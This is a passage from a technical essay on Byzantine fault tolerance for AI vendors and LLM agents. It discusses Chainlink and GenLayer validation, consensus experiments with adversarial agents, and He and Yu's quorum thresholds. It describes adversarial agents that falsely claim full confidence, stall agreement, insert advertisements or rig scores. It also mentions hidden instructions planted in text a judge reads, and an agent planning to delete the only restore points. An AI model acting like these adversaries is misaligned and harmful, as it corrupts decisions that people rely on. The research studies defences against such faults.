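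Many programs represent a text as a vector of 768 numbers. With *d* = 768, tolerating one faulty vendor takes 770 vendors, and tolerating two takes 1,539. These minimums apply even if a single trusted buyer collects all the vectors, because the argument for them is about what can be inferred from the inputs.

Treating each of the 768 numbers as a separate vote would need far fewer vendors, but it can produce a combination that makes no sense. Vaidya and Garg give an example in which three correct participants hold the probability lists (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Deciding each position separately may produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the range of the correct participants' values for that position, but the probabilities don't add up to 1.

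Even a valid average would leave the company with 768 numbers instead of an instruction it can follow. It could look for the reply closest to the average, but a faulty vendor may have written that reply.

### BASE and one specification for different programs

Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov (2001) built *BASE* on PBFT to handle replicas that differ. They wanted each replica to run a different existing program, so that one bug would be less likely to hit all of them. But different programs for the same job store their data differently and return replies that do not match.

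They wrote an abstract specification of the service, which describes what every replica should appear to do, and surrounded each program with a "conformance wrapper" that translates between the program and the specification. In one of their examples, an NFS file service, each program assigns its own internal labels to files, so two correct servers would give a client different labels for the same file. The specification has a common set of labels, and each wrapper keeps a table that links them to its own server's. The specification also fixes the order of directory entries. The replicas agree on timestamps instead of using their own clocks.

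The wrappers also translate a program's stored data into the abstract form and back, so a damaged replica can be rebuilt from the others even though they run different software.

BASE lets replicas run different programs and still gives PBFT replies it can match exactly, because the programs already implement the same published standard. The wrappers change labels and order but leave file contents unaltered, so a programmer can test whether the translation is right. Features missing from the specification, such as one unique to a single file system, are lost, and a mistake in the specification affects every replica.

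A schema for contract notices plays a similar role, but someone first has to work out from a sentence what goes in each field. Vendor C made its mistake at that step.

### Chainlink's corporate-action records

Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, has tried to make unstructured answers about financial notices comparable. Companies announce corporate actions, such as dividends and share splits, to their investors in press releases and PDF files with no standard layout. Banks and fund managers often re-enter and recheck the details by hand.

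In an earlier pilot, the payments network Swift compared corporate-action messages that its members had already put into a Swift format. An ordinary translation program converted them for comparison, much as a BASE wrapper would. Chainlink aimed to work from the original announcements instead.

Chainlink's *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains* describes the first phase, carried out in 2024 with Euroclear, Swift and six banks and asset managers. The process ran as follows:

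1. Software converts the announcement to plain text.
2. Language models identify the type of event, and a standard prompt for that type tells them which details to extract.
3. Each computer in Chainlink's network asks GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fill in a fixed set of fields based on industry standards.
4. The computer compares the three outputs and accepts them only if they match completely.
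5. The computers then compare results with one another. If they agree, the network signs the record and publishes it on blockchains.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against different faults. The comparison between computers protects against a computer that breaks down or alters a record. Every computer asks the same three models, so the buyer gets at most three separate readings of the announcement, however many computers are compared.

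Requiring all three models to match applies the rule of hiring *f* + 1 vendors, with *f* = 2, so one dissenting model can block a correct record. Chainlink says it chose this requirement "to emphasize accuracy over liveness".

The models reached consensus on all the fixed-income events but differed on 7.2% of the equity events, which Chainlink attributes to a Vodafone dividend announced in a 51-page earnings report with tables and images. The system marked that record for manual review, which is the right outcome for a design that puts safety first. Chainlink lists only eight fixed-income events from four companies, and only ten companies for equities, so 7.2% is about one event in fourteen.

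These figures measure how often the models agreed, not how often they were right. All three models received the same extracted text and prompt, so a table scrambled in step 1 could cause all three to make the same error.

### What the 100% figure measures

The second phase, which Chainlink reported in September 2025, involved 24 institutions and added announcements in Spanish and Chinese. The system now compares records field by field, and its operators can set the share of models that must agree. Chainlink reports consensus on every event and "100% data accuracy".

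Chainlink credits the accuracy figure to two new roles. "Attestors", such as securities depositories, inspect the extracted record and sign it, which changes its status from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". "Contributors", such as exchanges, supply details missing from the announcement. The 100% figure therefore describes records that a competent institution has checked and completed, so it can't be used as the error rate for a vote among language models. Chainlink describes the sample only as "numerous" corporate actions.

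Announcements often omit the ISIN, the 12-character code that identifies a security. Chainlink's one claim about the models alone is that they inferred the missing codes correctly in all test cases. Agreement is weak evidence that an inferred code is correct, because nobody can check it against the announcement. The ISIN's final check digit exposes most typing errors, but another security's valid code would pass. The buyer needs an outside register to confirm the code, and with that register it can look the code up without a vote.

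Comparing answers field by field makes consensus easier to reach but brings back the problem in Vaidya and Garg's example. Suppose a notice offers a choice between paying EUR 47,000 by 29 March and paying EUR 48,000 by 2 April. Vendor A returns the first option and B the second, and both are correct. A faulty vendor C returns EUR 47,000 by 2 April. A majority vote on each field gives EUR 47,000, from A and C, and 2 April, from B and C. The company then pays the discounted amount after the discount has expired, a combination only the faulty vendor proposed. Fields that depend on each other should be compared together.

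The first phase covered only events that leave the investor no choice. Chainlink planned to add events with options later, and a fixed set of fields is most likely to lose information on those. A schema for the company's notice could have a box for "conditional: yes or no", and all four vendors might tick "yes". The record would be unanimous and correct, but the accounts department still wouldn't know from it to ask for proof of insurance. Chainlink's plans for a third phase describe share splits as needing "more interpretive logic", although the first phase's sample already included several.

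The partners' statements support the project's aim more than its figures. Dan Doney of DTCC, which runs central parts of the American securities market, said it had "welcomed the opportunity to bring this use case to life". Stéphanie Lheureux of Euroclear stressed the need for common standards. Mark Garabedian of Wellington Management came closest to an endorsement, saying that the platform supports "timely, reliable data delivery". None of the three mentions the 100% figure, and their remarks all appear in Chainlink's own report. A later DTCC announcement about its work with Chainlink concerns collateral instead. In the trade press, Ledger Insights' *DTCC, Swift, Euroclear in blockchain, AI Chainlink trials for corporate actions* says the system could significantly reduce costs but "doesn't claim to solve every issue".

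### GenLayer and validators that judge equivalence

GenLayer is a blockchain designed for questions that do not fit into fixed fields. Its programs, called Intelligent Contracts, can read web pages and consult language models, for example to interpret a clause in an agreement. According to GenLayer, each validator, a participant that checks results, runs an AI model such as GPT, Llama or Claude.

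According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, the network normally picks five validators at random for each transaction and makes one of them the leader. The leader carries out the task and proposes an output, and the others judge whether it is acceptable under what GenLayer calls the Equivalence Principle. A majority can provisionally accept the output, as GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* explains, and the result becomes final unless someone successfully challenges it within a set period.

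The developer of each contract decides which answers count as equivalent. GenLayer offers strict equality for tasks with one exact output, comparison by a language model against criteria the developer writes, and custom code. The company could use strict equality for the date and amount, and a language model for the insurance condition. If the validators can't reach consensus, the network may choose a new leader or mark the transaction "Undetermined".

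This arrangement avoids the bound for large answer sets because the validators answer yes or no to one proposed sentence instead of choosing among countless possible ones. If at most two of the five are faulty, at least one correct validator has approved any accepted proposal, but that approval is only as reliable as the validator's judgment.

In He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, validators also vote yes or no. An agent that wants to change a cloud system must write the change as a contract listing the resources, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. Each validator's signed vote includes a short code computed from that exact contract, which identifies what it approved. In one example, an agent short of disk space plans to delete a directory called "active" because it takes the name to mean backups in progress, but the directory holds the only usable restore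 points. A classical protocol would copy the deletion to every server, whereas a validator could reject it.

In He and Yu's tests, a single validating agent approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while their full system approved 0.3%. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, even though those are where a buyer of free-text answers most needs a reliable judge.

### When the judge of equivalence is wrong

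A language model that compares two answers may reject a correct one because the wording is unfamiliar, which delays the result, or accept one whose meaning differs in a way that matters. For example, "proof of insurance on file" and "proof of insurance valid on the payment date" look alike, but an expired certificate would block the payment only under the second.

Suppose each of the four validators judging the leader has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer, and two approvals plus the leader's own vote make a majority. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer passes about 5% of the time. If all four use the same model and make the same errors, it passes 10% of the time, as it would with a single judge.

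Unlike equality, equivalence in this sense also isn't transitive. A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C. Suppose three validators hold the dates 1, 2 and 3 April, and each accepts any date within a day of its own. Whichever validator leads will get at least two of the three votes, so the result depends on the random choice of leader. This is harder to notice with sentences, because nobody has measured how far apart two of them are.

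GenLayer illustrates the principle with the question of whether the Mona Lisa is the most beautiful painting in the world. One model might say yes because of the colours and another yes because of the smile. The two answers are equivalent if only the "yes" matters, but not if the buyer also wants the reasons, as it usually does in a contract dispute. In that case, the developer has to state in the criteria beforehand that the reasons count.

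The judge also has to read what the leader wrote, so it is as exposed to hidden instructions as an orchestrator that reads vendors' replies. He and Yu list this among the possible attacks on their design.

GenLayer's main remedy for a bad decision is an appeal. Under its *Appeals Process*, anyone who objects has to post a bond, and new validators join the original group to reassess the transaction. GenLayer's overview describes a "fresh, larger validator set", which would be better if it meant the first group's mistakes no longer counted. Either way, someone has to notice the error and think it worth the bond within the appeal period, which *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* gives as 30 minutes. A company that hired vendors to avoid reading the notice itself is unlikely to object in time.

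Appeals help only if most validators tend to be right. In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor says that "even if some LLMs fail, the majority decision remains reliable". That holds while fewer than half of them fail in the same direction. If most validators tend to misread a notice, the larger group that an appeal brings in is more likely to confirm the mistake.

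*AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* also raises the possibility that all the validators choose the same model. Castellana, who speaks for GenLayer in the article, replies that every query uses a new seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens, and so produces a different answer. A new seed varies the wording and can help when a model errs only occasionally, but it doesn't change the model's tendencies. If the model usually counts the thirty days from delivery, most seeds will produce 29 March, and validators that run the same model will probably accept that date.

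## Experiments in which language-model agents run the agreement themselves

The 1980 theorem guarantees that an agreement procedure exists for 3*f* + 1 participants, provided that the correct ones carry it out exactly. Servers do this by running code, but several research groups have instead prompted language models with the task and let them propose values, read each other's messages and decide when they have agreed. Their experiments measure how often these agents behave like correct participants when not under attack, and what a few adversaries can do.

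### Choosing a number between 0 and 50

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. A round went as follows:

1. Each agent proposes a number and gives a short public reason for it.
2. It receives everybody else's proposals and reasons.
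3. It votes to stop or to continue.

The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A vote to stop produces a valid consensus when all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it; otherwise the consensus is invalid. If the game reaches the 50-round limit without that vote, there is no consensus.

Without adversaries, this task is trivial for an ordinary program. Every agent sees the same proposals, so the group would agree if each agent chose the lowest number from the first round. The agents in the experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models from Alibaba. They reached valid consensus in 41.6% of the 600 runs without an adversary.

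| Runs without adversaries | Share reaching valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 (both models) | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 (both models) | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention traitors | 75.4% |

The larger model did much better, and larger groups did worse. The effect of the warning is more surprising, since none of these runs included traitors. Mentioning that some might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate by about 16 percentage points, and groups without the warning converged in half the time. A company that tells its vendors' agents to be suspicious of one another may therefore reduce liveness even if all of them are honest.

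The agents may have struggled partly because they had no rule for breaking ties. They were instructed each round to look at the number most agents were proposing, but at the start there often isn't one. If one agent holds 10 and another holds 40, and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree. The agents also worked from a compact summary of earlier rounds, with the reasons cut short.

### Adding one to four adversaries

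Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. Even one adversary made valid consensus much rarer, but the group seldom stopped on a bad result. Most failed runs reached the time limit, so the adversaries harmed liveness far more than they harmed agreement or validity.

These adversaries were weak by the standards of the theorem. They could propose any number and give any reason, but they couldn't forge identities or suppress messages. They also had to send the same message to everyone, whereas the 1980 proof depends on a participant that tells two others different things. An ordinary program could have made the honest agents agree every time, because any fixed rule applied to the same list gives the same number. This holds even with four adversaries among twelve agents, although the theorem requires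 13 agents to tolerate four adversaries.

The rules of the game also made deadlock easy. Berdoz and colleagues told the adversaries that they would win if the deadline passed, and that voting to continue was usually best. With three or four adversaries voting to continue, the group could reach the two-thirds threshold of eight votes only if all eight honest agents voted to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. In the prompt that warned of traitors, one line required *all* agents to propose the same number, while the winning condition further down required this only of the honest ones. An honest agent that took the first line literally would never have voted to stop while a traitor proposed a different number.

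The game requires the result to be an honest agent's starting value, which is the strict kind of validity covered by Neiger's theorem. With 51 possible numbers, no procedure can guarantee this against one adversary unless the group has at least 52 members. Invalid results were rare, so this limit explains few of the failures. Even so, the agents in the adversarial runs could not have guaranteed a perfect score, however well they reasoned.

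### Trimming the extremes

Agents asked to agree on a number often move towards the average. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) reports this as the main strategy of agents running on ChatGPT 3.5. Averaging is a sensible way for honest agents to converge, but one adversary can pull the average towards a number it chooses, such as 50, by proposing it repeatedly.

Dolev, Lynch and three colleagues published a remedy in 1986 in their work on approximate agreement, in which correct participants only need to end up with values close to one another. Each participant sorts the values it receives, discards the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, and computes its next value from the rest. At most *f* values come from faulty participants, so every remaining value lies between the lowest and highest correct values.

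Suppose three correct participants hold 10, 20 and 30, and a faulty fourth sends them 0, 20 and 50 respectively. The first sorts 0, 10, 20 and 30, drops the lowest and highest, and averages 10 and 20 to get 15. In the same way, the second gets 20 and the third gets 25. The range of the correct values has shrunk from 20 to 10 despite the faulty participant's conflicting messages. Repeating the step brings the values as close together as desired. The method still needs 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

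Anand and Pappas tried this filter on language models. Each group had 15 honest agents, all running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, plus a growing number of adversaries. The agents again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, but they saw only the previous round's proposals and played for a fixed number of rounds, without a vote to stop. The theorem allows agreement with up to seven adversaries, because 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1, but the agents often failed to agree when there were two.

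In the filtered runs, the agents saw only the proposals left after trimming. The table shows, for three temperature settings, the share of runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number.

| Temperature | No adversaries | Two adversaries | Two, with filter | Four adversaries | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
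| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so it is rough. Other batches with two adversaries and no filter gave results from 20% to 70%. But the filter's benefit is too large and consistent to be chance, and it also appeared in the main series, which had 30 runs per setting. Letting the agents play up to 30 rounds did not make up for the lack of a filter.

Even with no adversaries, filtering out the six lowest and six highest proposals raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. A small model apparently makes fewer mistakes when the list is narrower. This is useful to a buyer who knows only an upper limit on *f*, because overestimating *f* did no harm here.

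Anand and Pappas also found that the filter kept working when there were more adversaries than the theorem allows. This is consistent with the theorem, because a procedure that cannot withstand every adversary beyond the bound may still withstand a particular one. The adversaries in this experiment were instructed to push towards the top or bottom of the range and were not told about the filter. If nine of them join the 15 honest agents, with four proposing numbers near 0 and five near 50, discarding nine values from each end removes all nine adversarial values and nine honest ones, leaving six honest values from the middle. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary who stayed inside the honest range could evade the filter. One who could also equivocate might keep half the group near 20 and the other half near 30.

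Anand and Pappas's success rates aren't comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, although both papers use the term "valid consensus". Anand and Pappas count any number that all the honest agents share, whoever proposed it, so fifteen agents that always answered 25 would have scored 100%.

Trimming also requires values that can be ordered. It can discard a payment date that is far too early, but the sentence about proof of insurance can't be placed on a scale. Protocols for such answers need another way to decide which to discard, and the designs below all use a score.

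### Confidence-weighted voting and the 86% claim

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CP-WBFT, a method that weights each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it, works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. That is far above the one third that the theorem allows.

CP-WBFT measures confidence in one of two ways. In the prompt version, the agent states a number between 0 and 1 after its answer. In the hidden version, a small classifier takes the model's internal activations, averages them over the words of the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they had marked as correct or incorrect.

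Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. Next, the system groups identical answers and picks the group with the highest *average* confidence, using the number of agents only to break ties. A single agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats six with 0.90.

The "Byzantine" agents in the experiments were weaker models with no instructions to lie. In the hidden version, the honest agent ran LLaMA3.1-8B and the six others ran its predecessor, LLaMA3-8B. In the prompt version, GPT-4o-mini was the honest model and GPT-3.5-turbo the Byzantine one. The three tasks were school mathematics, common sense, and telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly.

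In the hidden version, one agent in seven had the right answer at the start, and the system chose the right answer to every question under all seven arrangements of who could talk to whom. In one of these arrangements, a star with a Byzantine agent at its centre, the agents did not agree, and an average of only two in seven ended up with the right answer.

The prompt version did much worse. When every agent could talk to every other, it chose the right answer to nine of the ten mathematics questions but only three of the ten safety questions. Even the mathematics result is weak evidence of fault tolerance. Before any of the seven agents communicated, 49 of their 70 answers were right. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the six "Byzantine" agents answered correctly at least 39 times out of 60.

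A similar problem affects the paper's comparison with "traditional agents", which tolerated at most two or three malicious agents out of seven. Zheng and colleagues supplied the traditional agents' answers directly. On the mathematics task, traditional groups with two malicious agents usually started with 71% right answers, while language-model groups with six started with 63% to 71%. Both kinds of group therefore faced about the same number of wrong answers, even though they differed widely in how many agents were labelled malicious.

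CP-WBFT can tolerate more than one third faulty agents because it assumes that those agents reveal how likely they are to be wrong. The impossibility proof relies on a faulty participant being able to send exactly what a correct one would send. A confidence signal that nobody can fake removes that possibility, and the number of faulty agents then hardly matters. Zheng and colleagues got the same perfect score with 14 Byzantine agents out of 15. But an agent that can lie about its answer can also claim a confidence of 1.0. If the honest agents all report less than that, a single liar's answer wins.

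A model's activations would be harder to fake, but a buyer of AI work can't read them because vendors keep their models private. The classifier is also less reliable than its results on ten chosen questions suggest. On a wider set of mathematics questions, it judged about 84% of LLaMA3's answers correctly, and 23% of the answers it marked as right were wrong.

### Evaluators and the geometric median

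Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, split the work between agents that answer and agents that mark the answers. They wanted to avoid relying on a leader, because a run of malicious leaders causes delays and a group may approve a leader's mediocre answer while better ones exist. Their system, DecentLLMs, works as follows:

1. Worker agents answer the question separately and send their answers to all the evaluators. A reliable broadcast protocol, which is ordinary code, prevents a worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
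2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for faults such as invented facts and bad logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of protocol, so that they all hold the same set.
4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the score lists, adds up the result, and returns the answer with the highest total.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the given points. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. A few extreme scores can move an average by any amount, but a minority can move the geometric median only a limited distance. Jo and Park assume signed messages, a known limit on delays and an honest majority in each group, which fits the smaller bound of 2*f* + 1.

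On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for voting on a leader's proposal with a two-thirds quorum, and 50 with a simple majority. They didn't run those rival systems, but estimated their scores by assuming that the leader's answer was about the worst that could still collect enough votes. The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were much stronger than the workers, which were open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The paper doesn't report how many questions one of these evaluators would have got right by answering them itself, which a buyer would want to know.

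Jo and Park concede that the malicious workers were easy to spot, because they inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random. Honest mistakes were harder to spot. In the one example for which they publish all the scores, the winning answer was right and scored 88.2, but an honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two right ones. That worker resembles vendor C, which gave the date 29 March and included no advertisements.

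Jo and Park then added malicious evaluators to this example, each giving full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. With eight honest evaluators, the malicious worker did not win when there were six malicious evaluators, but it won when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority.

The published scores suggest that the geometric median was partly responsible. Every honest evaluator gave the best answer at least 66 points out of 100 and the malicious answer at most 39. With seven liars added, the ordinary median of the 15 totals would be 66 for the best answer and 39 for the malicious one, so the best answer would still have won. The geometric median uses the lists of five scores, not their totals, and seven identical lists can pull it harder in one direction than eight honest lists that differ among themselves. Its guarantee that a minority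 can't move the result without limit doesn't ensure that the result stays close to the honest scores.

### Agents that mark each other's answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, repaired the weak point in CP-WBFT by having the recipient of an answer judge it. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question and scores its own answer. It then repeats these steps for six rounds:

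1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each of their answers itself, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers it scored below its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

This method works like the trimming filter, except that each agent discards neighbours based on a model's assessment instead of the size of a number. Each agent may have at most *F* unreliable neighbours. The network must also be connected well enough that discarding *F* neighbours per agent does not split it into groups that exchange no messages. Lee and colleagues express this as (*F* + 1)-robustness, which requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours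 outside its own group.

Most of the tests used seven agents: four running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answer with a claimed confidence of 1.0. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, used three adversaries and no weak agents. The last two columns of the table give the share of questions that most of the non-adversarial agents ended up answering correctly when all seven agents could talk to one another.

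| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents before talking | After CP-WBFT | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Mathematics (500 questions) | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

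CP-WBFT failed when an adversary lied about its confidence. It got only 10% of questions right, even though the four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents had all answered every question correctly. The 86% tolerance therefore depends on adversaries reporting their confidence honestly.

Self-Anchored Consensus held up far better, but in the last row the four strong agents knew every answer before the discussion and lost about 7% of them during it. With seven agents and at most three faulty, a program that accepted any answer with four matching votes would have scored 100% using seven model calls per question. Self-Anchored Consensus makes one call per agent at the start and two per round, or 91 in all.

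The discussion raised the weak agents' accuracy on the 500 mathematics questions from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%. But it didn't produce agreement in the classical sense. With GPT-4o-mini, the strong agents ended up right on 78% of questions and the weak ones on 34%, so honest agents must often have finished with different answers, and someone still had to count the votes to choose one.

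The robustness condition guarantees that any answer that survives the filter scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but not that it is correct. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. For example, an agent that always counts the thirty days from delivery would give 29 March a high score and 2 April a low one. Lee and colleagues also tested only one kind of adversary, which never tried to plant instructions in the text that the other agents read and scored.

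### How far the results apply to stronger models

The two number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than what a vendor would sell in late 2026. Stronger models are better at reaching agreement when there are no adversaries. On the consensus task in *AgentsNet* (2025), which is scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.69 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67. The 41.6% that Berdoz and colleagues found therefore can't be used as an estimate for current systems.

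Group size matters less for stronger models as well. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two meaningless options and let one agent at a time update its opinion after seeing everyone else's. With 50 agents, groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 runs, and groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku in none. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

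*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where *m* is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then picks that option 55% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

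For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A later re-examination, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), attributes the limit to how well a model perceives its peers' opinions. That may be only part of the explanation, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models, or between short and long lists, when the models only had to count. A pool of four or seven vendors is well below these limits.

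There is much less evidence on how strong models handle adversaries. The GPT-5.6 Sol test comes closest, but its adversaries only replayed poor answers. Nobody seems to have repeated either number game with adversaries on a leading model. The result is hard to predict because the adversaries would improve too. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, a small model had to invent the sabotage as well as resist it. In August 2026, METR described an attack by some 700 agents, which suggests that current agents can coordinate when they misbehave.

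Even with better scores, agents prompted to agree would lack the guarantee that the theorem gives a protocol, because that guarantee covers every run and every adversary within the limit. If the agents agreed in 99 runs out of 100, a payment system that used them to handle 10,000 notices a year would still fail on about 100 of them, for reasons unrelated to the notices.

### Leaving the agreement to ordinary code

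None of these experiments gives a buyer a reason to let agents run the agreement. The parts that worked reliably, which were the trimming filter in the number game and the broadcast and median in DecentLLMs, were ordinary programs. The buyer needs agents to read the notice. Once they return a date, a program can count the replies, or, if several parties have to share the result, a group of servers running PBFT can agree on it.

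For this to work, the program has to record each vendor's answer once and treat it as fixed, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. If the program asked vendor A again halfway through the protocol and got 29 March instead of 2 April, A would appear to equivocate even though it had followed its instructions both times.

Agents may still help to write the program. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes coding agents, including some running GPT-6.1 Sol, that search for new agreement protocols and measure the protocols' speed. Speed is easy to measure, but a flaw in such a protocol may appear only when messages arrive in one rare order. An established protocol with a published proof is fast enough for a handful of vendors.

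This division of labour restores the assumption that correct participants follow the procedure exactly, and it prevents one vendor's text from changing another's answer. However, weaker agents no longer improve through discussion. To keep that benefit, a buyer can record every vendor's first answer, let the vendors see one another's reasons, and then collect second answers. If 29 March had one vote before the discussion and four afterwards, the buyer knows that one vendor's argument persuaded three others, and should not count the result as four separate readings of the notice.

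## The honest quorum proposal and its thresholds for vendors that are wrong together

A program that records each vendor's answer once and counts the votes avoids the mistakes agents make when they run the agreement themselves, but the company can still end up with the wrong payment date. Three vendors may read the notice, sign their answers, reply on time, and each send the same answer to every recipient, yet all give the wrong date, 29 March. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, a July 2026 preprint by He and Yu, studies this kind of failure. "Honest" in the title means only that a vendor obeys the protocol.

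The proposal's example comes from cloud computing. An operator wants to give a read-only software account write access to a live system. Several AI validators receive the same request, policy and evidence. Each signs a single vote before the deadline, and enough of them approve the change. But the change breaks a rule meant to keep two systems separate. An auditor who checked the signatures and the vote count would find nothing wrong.

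He and Yu distinguish agreement on a result from its correctness, and its correctness from the safety of acting on it. For the company, "2 April" may be the right reading of the notice, but paying on that day is still a mistake if the supplier never submitted its proof of insurance.

### Why no count of endorsements can rule it out

Suppose the company receives two notices. In one, payment is due thirty days after delivery, and vendors A, B and C correctly return 29 March. In the other, payment is due thirty days after acceptance, but the same three vendors misread the notice and return 29 March again. A program that checks only which vendors signed which date gets the same input both times, so if it accepts the date for one notice, it must accept it for the other.

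The program could refuse both, but then it would reject a unanimous correct answer. A larger quorum doesn't help, because forty vendors can also be right about one notice and wrong about the other.

He and Yu prove a stricter version, in which the rule may also use a code that identifies the evidence. The two cases then involve the same notice but differ in a fact behind it. Suppose the notice gives 3 March as the date the buyer accepted the goods. That date is correct in one case, but in the other the buyer accepted them on 10 March. All the vendors return 2 April in both cases, so a rule that uses only their votes and the code for the notice can't distinguish the two.

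The argument has the same form as the 1980 proof, in which accounts could not tell a lying bank from a lying vendor. A fourth party or signatures solved that problem, but in this case nobody lies, so there are no forged or conflicting messages to expose.

The result holds only if there is no limit on how many vendors can be wrong together. He and Yu conclude that a system which guarantees correct results must supplement the votes with an exact test of the answer, a trusted verifier, evidence that settles the matter independently, or a limit on how many vendors will endorse the same false result. Their proposal develops the last option by making the limit an explicit assumption, so a designer has to say where it comes from.

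They also prove a lower limit on the risk. Suppose five of a company's nine vendors run the same model, the company accepts any date that five vendors agree on, and the model makes all five return the same wrong date on 2% of notices. The company then accepts a wrong date on at least 2% of notices. Hiring ten more vendors that run this model cannot lower that figure if the quorum stays at five.

### Two new limits alongside *f*

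He and Yu keep *f* as the limit on vendors that may do anything at all. They add two limits for the vendors that follow the protocol:

- *e* is the largest number of them that will endorse the same false result.
- *u* is the largest number whose support is unusable when the result is right. They may reject it, abstain, miss the deadline, give a different answer, or write the right answer in a form that the program can't match.

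Both are statistical limits, each with a stated probability of being exceeded. The quorum *q* then has to meet three conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | *q* > *f* + *e* | All the faulty vendors may join the honest ones that endorse a false result |
| Agreement | 2*q* − *n* > *f* | Two quorums must share at least one honest vendor |
| Liveness | *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u* | The remaining vendors must be able to reach the quorum by themselves |

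The agreement condition is PBFT's overlap rule, generalized to a quorum of any size, and it doesn't include *e* or *u*. A vendor that sincerely believes the date is 29 March sends that date to both accounts and the bank, so it can't help them reach different results.

A suitable quorum exists only if the safety and agreement conditions leave room below the liveness limit. This requires

*n* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* and *n* > 3*f* + 2*u*.

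If honest vendors never err or fall silent, *e* and *u* are zero and the second inequality becomes the classical *n* > 3*f*. With 3*f* + 1 vendors, the only possible quorum size is then 2*f* + 1, as in PBFT.

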